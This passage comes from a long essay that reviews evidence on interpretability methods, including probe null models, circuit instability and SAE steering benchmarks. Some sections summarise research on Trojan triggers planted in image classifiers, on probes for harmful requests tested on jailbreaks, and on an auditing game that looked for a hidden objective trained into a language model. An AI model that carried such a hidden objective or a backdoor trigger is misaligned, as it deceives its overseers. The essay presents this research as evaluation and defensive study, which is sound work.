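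In the third task, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. This time the team randomised only the main layers and kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each word. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, compared with about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The model does build up some spatial information, but a researcher who compared its last layer only with guessing would credit the layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

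The third experiment used a different null from the first, so it could answer a different question. Randomising everything tests whether training made a difference, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network. They can cherry-pick the null too, because one that is easy to beat makes any finding look impressive.

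Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses the information a probe has found. Pythia might represent the location of Paris but never use it to answer questions. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as ablation or patching, and interventions have a different problem.

### Two pathways, either of which is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to illustrate the problem. Its input, X, is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

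A researcher looking for the circuit has four candidates: A alone, B alone, both, and neither. She tests each one by fixing the units outside it at 0 and comparing its output with the full network's. The table also shows what happens if she forces one unit to 1 while X is 0. Forcing a unit outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
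|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuit with A alone and the circuit with B alone are both perfectly faithful, but they are incompatible as explanations because each treats the other's only unit as playing no part. Researchers usually prefer the smaller of two equally faithful circuits, but choosing the smaller one here rules out the correct answer (both units) and leaves a tie between the wrong ones. She can't break the tie with more inputs, because there are only two and she has tried both. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that several answers fit the available evidence, however much of it anyone collects.

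We can tell the candidate circuits apart by setting the units' values directly. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 is a form of activation patching, because 1 is the value A takes on the other input. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column.

Ablating the units one at a time would have misled her in another way. Removing either unit changes nothing because the other still works, so she might conclude that neither matters. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, backup heads took over.

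It is obvious which interventions to try in the tiny network, but in a large one a backup pathway may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would expose it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) deliberately searched for alternative circuits in language models by penalising each circuit for overlapping with the others. It reports several distinct circuits for a single task, each faithful, sparse and complete. A reader shown one faithful circuit therefore has the same problem as a reader shown ten clean features, because she doesn't know how many others would have passed the same tests.

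### An illusion in activation patching

Patching can go wrong when a researcher patches a direction instead of a whole unit. She has good reason to do this, because concepts may lie along directions, and she may use a program to find the direction that changes the answer most. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a patch can work by activating an alternate pathway.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Let x be +1 when the prompt is about France and −1 when it is about Italy. The network has three units with these values:

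h₁ = x,  h₂ = x,  h₃ = 0

The lead of "Paris" over "Rome" is h₁ + 3h₃. The third unit could affect the answer, but it is 0 on every real prompt, so the first unit alone determines the lead on those prompts. The second unit tracks the country but has no effect on the answer. Copying h₂ or h₃ from the Italy run into the France run therefore does not change the lead.

Now suppose that the search settles on the diagonal direction, in which h₂ and h₃ increase together. On the France prompt, the pair (h₂, h₃) is (1, 0), which we can split into a part along the diagonal and a part at right angles to it:

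(1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)

On the Italy prompt, the diagonal part is (−½, −½). Patching puts this in place of (½, ½) and leaves the rest alone, so the pair becomes

(−½, −½) + (½, −½) = (0, −1)

The lead for "Paris" is now 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, so the network outputs "Rome". Neither h₂ nor h₃ contributes to the answer on real prompts, even though the researcher seems to have found the direction that represents the country.

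She could discover the mistake by patching the two units separately, by noticing that h₃ has taken a value it never has on a real prompt, or by ablating both units and seeing that the answer stays the same. She can still use the diagonal direction to change the network's answer, but it is wrong as an explanation of how the network normally answers. The example proves only that the illusion is possible, not how often it occurs in real networks.

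### Scores and circuits that change with the settings

A faithfulness score depends on how the researcher computes it. Miller and colleagues (2024), as summarised in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), found that existing methods were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes, and concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues scored the same lists of connections in two ways. The strict method keeps only the connections on the list and overwrites the rest. The looser method, which is common, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one on the list. For one list in Pythia-1.4B, the looser method gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher. A reader who didn't know which method the team had used could think a circuit was nearly complete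 when it barely worked.

The type of ablation matters too. When the team added a group of connections to a circuit in Pythia-410M, accuracy rose by 45 points if they overwrote everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, but by only 0.1 points if they overwrote it with zeros. Zeros damage the network so badly that the larger circuit could hardly do the task either. Each figure therefore reflects the choice of ablation as well as the contribution of those connections.

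If the score changes with the settings, the circuit that a search program selects can change too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the circuit changes in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks, including indirect object identification. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each dataset.

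The overlap between two circuits here is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts instead gave a higher overlap of 0.80.

One reason for the instability is that a connection's importance varies between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a typical connection's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. Computing exact effects is slow, so researchers normally use a fast approximation, and with one popular version the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search averages these noisy values and keeps the highest-scoring connections, so a small change in the averages can add or drop many connections near the cut-off.

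Changing the method could have an even larger effect than changing the prompts. On a task where Llama had to complete a range of years with a later year, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave one of 28. The two circuits shared only 3 connections. Each disagreed with the full network on about 20 per cent of prompts, so there was no reason to prefer either one for its faithfulness.

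On indirect object identification, two settings gave circuits that shared only one connection. But both circuits disagreed with the network on 69 per cent of prompts. Poor circuits can differ for many reasons, so this case is weak evidence about whether good ones would agree.

Méloux and colleagues note that the instability would be expected if a task has many valid circuits, but that more prompts or better approximations might remove some of it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that differences between samples are largely benign, and that extremely poor scores often come from the way researchers define unfaithfulness. It treats rewording as a bigger problem, because it finds that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. It concludes that no comprehensive circuit for a task exists, since people can phrase the task in countless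 ways. The two papers thus disagree about which kind of variation is more serious.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

Mahale considered the problem from a regulator's point of view. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems reach decisions. If circuits are to serve as evidence, two competent analysts using the same tool on the same system should file compatible accounts.

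He chose indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and listed the options for seven analysis choices, such as the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the threshold for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, he registered a plan containing 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

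A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how widely it spreads over the network's components, which produced nine different statements. Two specifications drawn at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 89 per cent if all nine had been equally common. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the specifications, was that the behaviour comes from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28 per cent, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers. The evaluation metric was the most influential choice, but using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

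Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The whole network has 32,491 connections. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000, so in about 18 per cent of all pairs one circuit is a thousand times as large as the other, and the two could hardly have received the same description. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the disagreement about layers fell to 27.1 per cent. Analysts who agree on a size would therefore contradict each other at a much lower rate than the headline figure, but disagreement in more than a quarter of cases would still trouble a regulator.

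He also ran a null model, made of random circuits with the same sizes. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5 per cent of pairs and the random ones in 42.3 per cent, so the discovered circuits do carry information. But this average conceals a reversal:

| Connections in the circuit | Disagreement among discovered circuits | Disagreement among random circuits |
|---|---|---|
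| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random draw of 1,000 connections touches every component in the network, so every such draw gets the same description. These random circuits agree perfectly because the description is so coarse, and discovered circuits with 10,000 connections agree perfectly for the same reason.

Mahale, the sole author, studied one model and one task. He had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. The 73.2 per cent figure also depends on his grid, which weights every option equally, whereas real analysts would favour some over others. One of the four metrics rejected almost no circuits, so it accounts for 52 per cent of the results instead of the intended 25.

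His statements are also cruder than a specialist's would be. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by the roles of its heads, such as finding the repeated name or copying the other name. Two analysts could agree on those roles even if their circuits were weighted towards different layers.

### Different circuits with the same function

Mahale counts two circuits as different if their descriptions differ, even when the circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits do different things. In their main task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words and then the start of the same sequence again, as in "A B C D … A B C", and has to continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training text and added a mixed set as a control. They ran the circuit search three times for each of these five conditions in each of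 five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

At first the circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words were right on 92 per cent of prompts with common words, while circuits from common words were right on only 72 per cent of prompts with rarer ones. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that the model has separate machinery for rare words.

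The team then started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the extra connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the words the search had selected them for. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 76 points on those words and by 73 points on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap to the full circuit's accuracy. The apparent specialisation came mostly from how the search program chose among interchangeable connections.

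Repeating the search on the same kind of words gave a similar result. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three runs, but each circuit performed about as well on prompts from the other runs as on prompts from its own.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. The team therefore trained small transformers on a task that required two different mechanisms and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for each. This time, the same checks detected the difference. On the copying task, the checks could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points, and the team didn't look for specialisation in individual features or word positions. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same overall result.

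Mahale replies that his own circuits are not interchangeable, because they succeed on different examples. He measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and his circuits averaged 0.015. However, his smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples, while those of Bayat Makou and colleagues kept at least 80 per cent of the network's accuracy in every model but the smallest. Perhaps only accurate circuits are interchangeable in function.

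Kappa may not settle the dispute anyway. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. But two circuits that are each right 88 per cent of the time would agree on 79 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated (0.88² + 0.12²), so the reported agreement could also be close to chance. The better evidence for a shared computation is that the extra connections helped every band about equally.

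Equal performance also doesn't make a circuit complete. In the tiny network with units A and B, the two one-unit circuits always give the same output, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Either circuit is enough to predict the output, but removing it won't disable the behaviour, because the other unit takes over.

Removing a copying circuit, however, reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to almost zero in the rest, so each circuit contained something the model could not replace. The connections common to all conditions included most of a well-known copying mechanism, in which some attention heads record which word came before and others use that record to find what came next. The description of what these heads do is therefore more trustworthy than the exact list of connections around them.

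### Keeping only what recurs

One response to instability is to repeat the search many times and keep only the parts that turn up almost every time. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a version with a mathematical guarantee. Their program makes 1,000 copies of the dataset, deletes each example from each copy with probability q, and runs the search on every copy. A component goes into the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share t of the copies, with some allowance for sampling error. The result then stays the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or replacements, where r is the whole-number part of

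log(1.5 − t) / log q

The team used q = 0.6 and t = 0.95 for most of their image experiments. With these values, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Other settings allow more changes, up to 59 with larger datasets.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit used 13 per cent of the network's connections, while the circuit found by ordinary search used 30 per cent. Both got every answer right. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits for individual classes such as "African crocodile" used 34 per cent of the neurons instead of 70 and raised accuracy from 83 to 95 per cent.

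The accuracy figures for images are hard to interpret because the full network scored only 78 per cent on the same photographs. On a harder set, the network scored 7 per cent and the certified circuits 94 per cent. Circuits that succeed where the network fails are not reproducing its behaviour. The team tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The circuits' higher scores could mean that they capture the concept better, as Anani and colleagues believe, or that they are biased towards one answer.

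The guarantee also applies only to one search program with fixed settings, so it covers changes to a few examples but not a change of ablation or metric. In Mahale's grid, holding the metric fixed reduced the disagreement by about 14 percentage points, compared with only about 0.1 for holding the sample of prompts fixed. *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, a method that varies the scoring method and threshold as well as the examples, and looks for what stays stable across all of them.

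A stable circuit can still be incorrect, as in the network with units A and B. A search program that always breaks ties in favour of the first unit will return A on every copy of the dataset, so the certified circuit will omit B. If the program breaks ties at random, it will select each unit about half the time. Neither will pass the threshold, so the certified circuit will be empty, even though the network needs at least one of them to do the task.

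## Proofs of concept compared with simpler methods

An explanation can stay the same across all samples, seeds and metrics and still not help an engineer. A proof of concept shows that a method worked at least once, but not how often it fails, what resources it needs, what else it changes in the model, or whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

Casper's rule is that interpretability tools should be held to the same standard as other methods, so even the best interpretability tool is not enough if ordinary testing finds the same fault faster. Researchers have since compared several well-known uses of interpretability with other methods, and most did worse than they had seemed to when evaluated alone.

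### A model obsessed with a bridge

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a public demonstration of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations. In 2024, the company's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They turned up the feature's strength and let people talk to the altered model for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

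This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. But the researchers had found millions of features, and one success doesn't show how many of the others would steer the model equally well. The altered model also brought up the bridge in reply to most questions, relevant or not. That side effect was part of the demonstration's appeal, but it would be a defect in any ordinary product.

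Anthropic stressed that it had not used fine-tuning or a system prompt (instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), and called the method "a precise, surgical change". That fairly describes how steering differs from the alternatives. But an engineer who wants a model to talk about bridges would also ask whether steering works better than fine-tuning or a system prompt, and the announcement includes no measurements comparing them.

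### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the missing comparison between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and simpler methods. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so each one had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

In the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to bring in the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Another baseline, difference in means, needs only some texts that contain the concept and some that don't:

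d = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of d to its activations. The 144 example texts they used for each concept cost less than a cent in total.

A language model then marked each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

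3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent answer that repeatedly mentions bridges but only half answers the question gets marks of 2, 2 and 1, and a score of 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so the answer would score 0 if it ignored the question completely. For each method and concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and measured the score on the other half.

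They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The measure was the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.62 | not tested |
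| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature chosen with the example texts | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.91 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs on steering. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE scores hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the gap may well be wider in even larger models, which are usually better at following instructions.

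Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels for the SAEs' poor results. The detection scores support this, since choosing features using the example texts instead of the labels closed about nine-tenths of the gap to difference in means. However, a classifier that only counted words, using nothing from inside the model, did almost as well as the better-chosen features. Poor labels also can't fully explain the steering result, because the features that detected a concept better were no better at steering towards it.

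Selected examples could still have made SAE steering look excellent. With ties counted as half a win, the SAEs won 5.5 per cent of their comparisons with prompting and 41 per cent of those with difference in means. Across 500 concepts, 5.5 per cent is about 27 wins, easily enough for a set of examples in which a feature beats a prompt.

### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs by relying on bad labels. They labelled features of the larger Gemma model using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they recorded the share of words on which a feature was active, and treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They then scored each feature-tag pair on its hits, misses and false alarms.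 They penalised false alarms heavily. If 1 per cent of posts had the tag, one false alarm counted about as much as ten misses.

They also discarded tags with few posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the best 50 pairs. On several of the eleven sites, steering with the selected features scored about as high as the LoRA result published in *AxBench*, but lower than prompting. When they instead tested 100 random features with the official labels, the scores were close to those in *AxBench*.

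The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A randomly chosen feature with its automatic label steers poorly, and some carefully chosen features steer much better. Knowing this helps anyone who can choose which feature to use, but not someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept that has no good feature.

The claim that SAEs match LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because the LoRA score came from *AxBench*'s concepts and the new SAE scores came from Stack Exchange topics. When Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their own topics, its scores rose too, and they suggest that simpler labels may be the reason. LoRA might also have scored higher on these topics. They also say *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, but *AxBench* reports choosing a strength for each concept, so choosing a strength for each feature probably doesn't explain the improvement.

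They did guard sensibly against fitting their method to the test by tuning it on seven of the sites and one layer of the model, then including four new sites and a second layer in the final results. They are also frank about the practical value of steering with features, which they call an exercise in controlled damage. They think it is mainly useful in research, because it can confirm that a label describes what a feature does to the output.

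### Detecting a concept

SAEs might be more useful for reading a model than for steering it. The usual way to detect harmful requests, for example, is to train a probe on the model's raw activations. A probe on SAE features might do better when training examples are scarce or misleading, since it can rely on a few meaningful features instead of thousands of raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with simpler baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a simple classifier on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

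They measured what SAEs add to a practitioner's existing tools. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on one set of examples and recorded its score on another set. They then checked whether that score rose when they added SAE probes to the candidate methods. Scoring the chosen method on fresh examples avoids the winner's curse.

With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried the conditions where they expected SAEs to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one answer much rarer than the other, but the SAEs gave no meaningful improvement. When they flipped some of the labels or tested on a different kind of text, they compared a single SAE probe with a standard one, and the standard probe did better on average.

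One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Its automatically generated label was "mentions of living rooms", so someone who trusted the label would have expected the feature to work in any language.

These results concern SAEs from 2024 on Gemma 2, though the team also checked the main results on a Llama model of similar size. They compared eight SAE designs from late 2023 to the end of 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer designs reconstruct activations better, but that better reconstruction may not be a good guide to usefulness. The post also describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those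 the researchers had reported a few months earlier.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task with a direct use in safety. They trained probes to tell whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They then tested the probes on other collections of requests, including new jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) and requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction only to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

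A standard probe on all the activations coped better with unfamiliar requests than a probe on a few SAE features, the opposite of what the team expected. The standard probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar requests. A probe on a single SAE feature did worse, and probes on five or more features nearly matched the standard probe on familiar requests but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones.

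The researchers suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data. The probes improved, but not enough. Several members of the team had helped build the SAEs, so they had little reason to want this result.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs in one respect. Their features had helped the team notice that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before training any of the probes, so the standard probe also benefited from the SAEs. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but think they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

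Sam Marks, who worked on the auditing game described below, disputes what the result means. He argues that even a perfect SAE that split the activations into all the right concepts might not make a better probe, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an SAE probe that came close would have satisfied him, but that a large gap suggests the SAE didn't find the right concept.

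Marks seems right that a probing test doesn't measure how complete an SAE is. But he doesn't dispute that someone who has labelled examples and wants to detect harmful requests should train a standard probe. The DeepMind team thought such probes could already monitor the most advanced models using little compute.

### Finding planted faults

Casper had applied his own rule to tools for image networks two years earlier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve faults, called Trojans, in a network that classifies photographs. A Trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger is present. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted onto a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain.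 The other four were ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which tended to make the network answer "cicada".

The researchers then used nine methods to compute images that would produce each wrong answer. If a method works, its images for "cicada" should contain something like a fork. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of its images per Trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

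The best methods averaged below 50 per cent, and none worked for the visual styles. Two versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing sign of success, although the technique had produced some of the field's most striking pictures. People did best when shown the images from all nine methods together, but the improvement over the best single method was not statistically significant.

The multiple-choice format also made the methods look better than they were. If a share k of people recognise the trigger and everyone else guesses, the share of right answers is

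k + (1 − k)/8

A score of 50 per cent would then mean that only about 43 per cent had recognised it. A real auditor has no list of eight options and may not know there is anything to find.

The team also tested 16 saliency methods. Their task was easier because each method was given an image that already contained the pasted trigger and only had to highlight it. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using the network. Without that baseline, highlighting a smiley-face trigger would have looked like evidence that a method worked.

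Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the planted faults, like those in other model organisms, may have been easier to find than real ones, and that twelve Trojans can't represent every kind of failure. The best of the seven existing methods came from earlier work by Casper, and the two new methods were variants of that method. The scores are for image tools from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can find faults in a language model now.

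### When searching the data is enough

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. The game was harder than the Trojan test because the teams had no list of possible answers. SAEs were among the tools for finding the objective, which made the game one of the more encouraging applications for supporters of interpretability. But according to Marks, semantic search, which here means searching the model's training data by meaning instead of exact words, was also a good baseline.

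He concludes that interpretability was less necessary for this task than he had thought, because ordinary methods reveal more about training data than he expected. This conclusion may not hold for an outside auditor who has the model but not its training data. Unlike the developer, she can't search the data, so an SAE might still be the better tool for her.

Marks also gives an example from his own work, a classifier of short biographies that relied on gender when it shouldn't. He and his colleagues looked through its SAE features, judged which ones were about gender, and removed them. Almost no other method seemed able to do this, because they assumed they had no labelled data that separated gender from the right answer. Later, someone found that deleting the gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder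 cases, though he still thinks interpretability could help most with those.

Marks distinguishes two lessons people can draw when a simple baseline does well. The task may have been easier than it looked, which makes success on it weaker evidence for the method. Tasks where interpretability has an advantage may also be rarer than people hoped. When the winning baseline is a probe, its supporters may want to count it as a success for interpretability because it reads the model's activations. He rejects this if people use the probe only as a classifier and learn nothing from the direction it finds.

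### How comparisons mislead

A comparison can favour a new method because researchers put too little effort into the old one. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible reason. When both kinds of probe read only the activations at the last word of a text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When SAE probes could use a feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, but ordinary probes still read only the last word, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when ordinary probes also had a good way to read the whole text.

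The 19.6 per cent figure was measured correctly, but much of the advantage came from using more of the text. The Anthropic researchers also gave their baseline the whole text, but they took the highest value of each raw activation separately, which works poorly because a single raw activation usually has no clear meaning. It is better to put equal effort into making each method work than to treat both the same way, since the same treatment may suit only one of them.

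The task can favour one method over another. Jørgensen and Hansen think it can seem unfair to compare steering with prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions. An engineer who only wants the best result can ignore this objection, because she benefits from that training anyway. The objection is more relevant if she wants to control a model that might ignore its instructions. *AxBench* used ordinary requests, so its scores don't show how well prompting would work on an uncooperative model.

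The comparison also depends on which costs researchers count. An SAE is expensive to train, but it then provides thousands of features without any labelled examples, whereas a simpler method needs new examples for every concept. At *AxBench*'s prices, avoiding those examples saves little, since examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. But while a language model can easily write a paragraph about bridges, reliable examples of a model deceiving its users may be very expensive or impossible to get. Which method does better could therefore depend on the concept.

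A shared benchmark prevents some of these problems because researchers can't choose whichever test suits their own method. *MIB* argues for shared benchmarks on these grounds, and describes a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important. If that claim is wrong, everyone who uses the benchmark works towards the wrong goal. In *AxBench*, for instance, the score depends on a language model's judgement, and Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the right concept but got a 0 for it. Researchers who compete on that score may end up with methods tailored to that model's judgement.

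A fair comparison has to start by specifying the task and what the person doing it would have, such as whether they can see the model's weights or only its answers, whether they have the training data, and whether they have two labelled examples or a thousand. Researchers should then develop every method within those limits, with the same time for tuning, and run only the final versions on the test examples. The results should include the damage to the model's other abilities. In *AxBench*, increasing the steering strength made models follow the user's instructions less well under every method, so two methods are comparable only if they cause similar damage or if the score accounts for it.

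### Problems that nobody has named

In all of these tests, someone already knew the answer. Supporters of SAEs can reasonably object that such tests leave out the main advantage of SAEs. To build a probe for harmful requests, someone has to think of harmful requests and collect examples. An SAE produces features without anyone specifying them in advance, and one of them may reveal a problem that nobody had considered.

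Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to such discoveries. He expects more from cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model's answers might reflect its own beliefs or what it thinks the user believes. When the user is right, the answer is the same either way, so researchers can't use labelled answers from those cases to distinguish the two. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would arise often, because anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could instead put it into creating better data.

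There is some evidence that SAEs help with discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that was good at telling ChatGPT text from human text, and saw that it mostly responded to punctuation. They then found that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, so a probe could do well without learning any other difference. Another feature led them to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct.

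In both cases, the team later showed that an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. This weakens the case for SAEs, but less than it may seem, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for when they tried the probe. Someone who started with the probe might have given up too early or looked in the wrong place. A fair comparison would require separate teams to search the same model or dataset for the same number of hours, without knowing what the others had found.

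Such a test can work even when nobody knows how many problems there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team with SAEs finds 12 real problems and a team without them finds 10, with 6 on both lists, for a total of 16 different problems. The team with SAEs found 6 of the other team's 10, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the problems, the total is 12 / 0.6, or 20, and about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. The estimate assumes that the problems one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious problems, so the true total is probably higher than 20.

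## Whether the demonstrations add up to progress

Someone judging the whole field can read only about the projects that people wrote up, and people are more likely to write up the ones that worked. Two teams that search the same model can estimate how many problems they both missed by comparing their full lists, but she has no full list of projects from which to make a similar estimate.

### Which results get published

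Unreported failures can make a method look much more successful than it is. Suppose forty teams try a method, each on a different task, and it works for ten of them. All ten write papers, but only three of the thirty teams that fail report the failure. A reader would then find thirteen papers, ten of them favourable, and put the success rate at 77 per cent when it is really 25 per cent. This could happen even if every paper was honest and used random samples and fair baselines.

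Asiaee's weighting for oversampled cases would correct this. If only one failure in ten gets published, each published failure should count ten times, and the success rate is 10 / (10 + 3 × 10), or 25 per cent again. But this requires knowing how often failures go unpublished, and in mechanistic interpretability there are only hints. DeepMind's team working on factual recall left out the details of its toy experiments, reportedly because the results were all negative. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had changed direction. A commenter, evidently Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and long-standing critic of the field, thanked Nanda for writing it and added that "most people pivot quietly."

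Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish much of their interpretability work on the web without peer review. This makes failures easier to publish, since no referee can reject them as uninteresting, but it also lets each company decide alone what to release.

Caveats also get lost when people retell a result. An article about how Claude plans its rhymes can be accurate and still leave out the low success rate that Lindsey and colleagues disclosed. People simplify bad news too. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) begin by reporting that Google DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability, and only much later specify that they mean SAEs. Google DeepMind says it did this because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, not because it thought them useless.

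### Counting what papers disclose

Casper checked four NeurIPS papers from 2021 and found no convincing evaluation in any of them. That sample is too small and too old to describe the field now. Even if he had drawn the four at random, more than half of all such papers could still have one. Two audits from 2026 go further.
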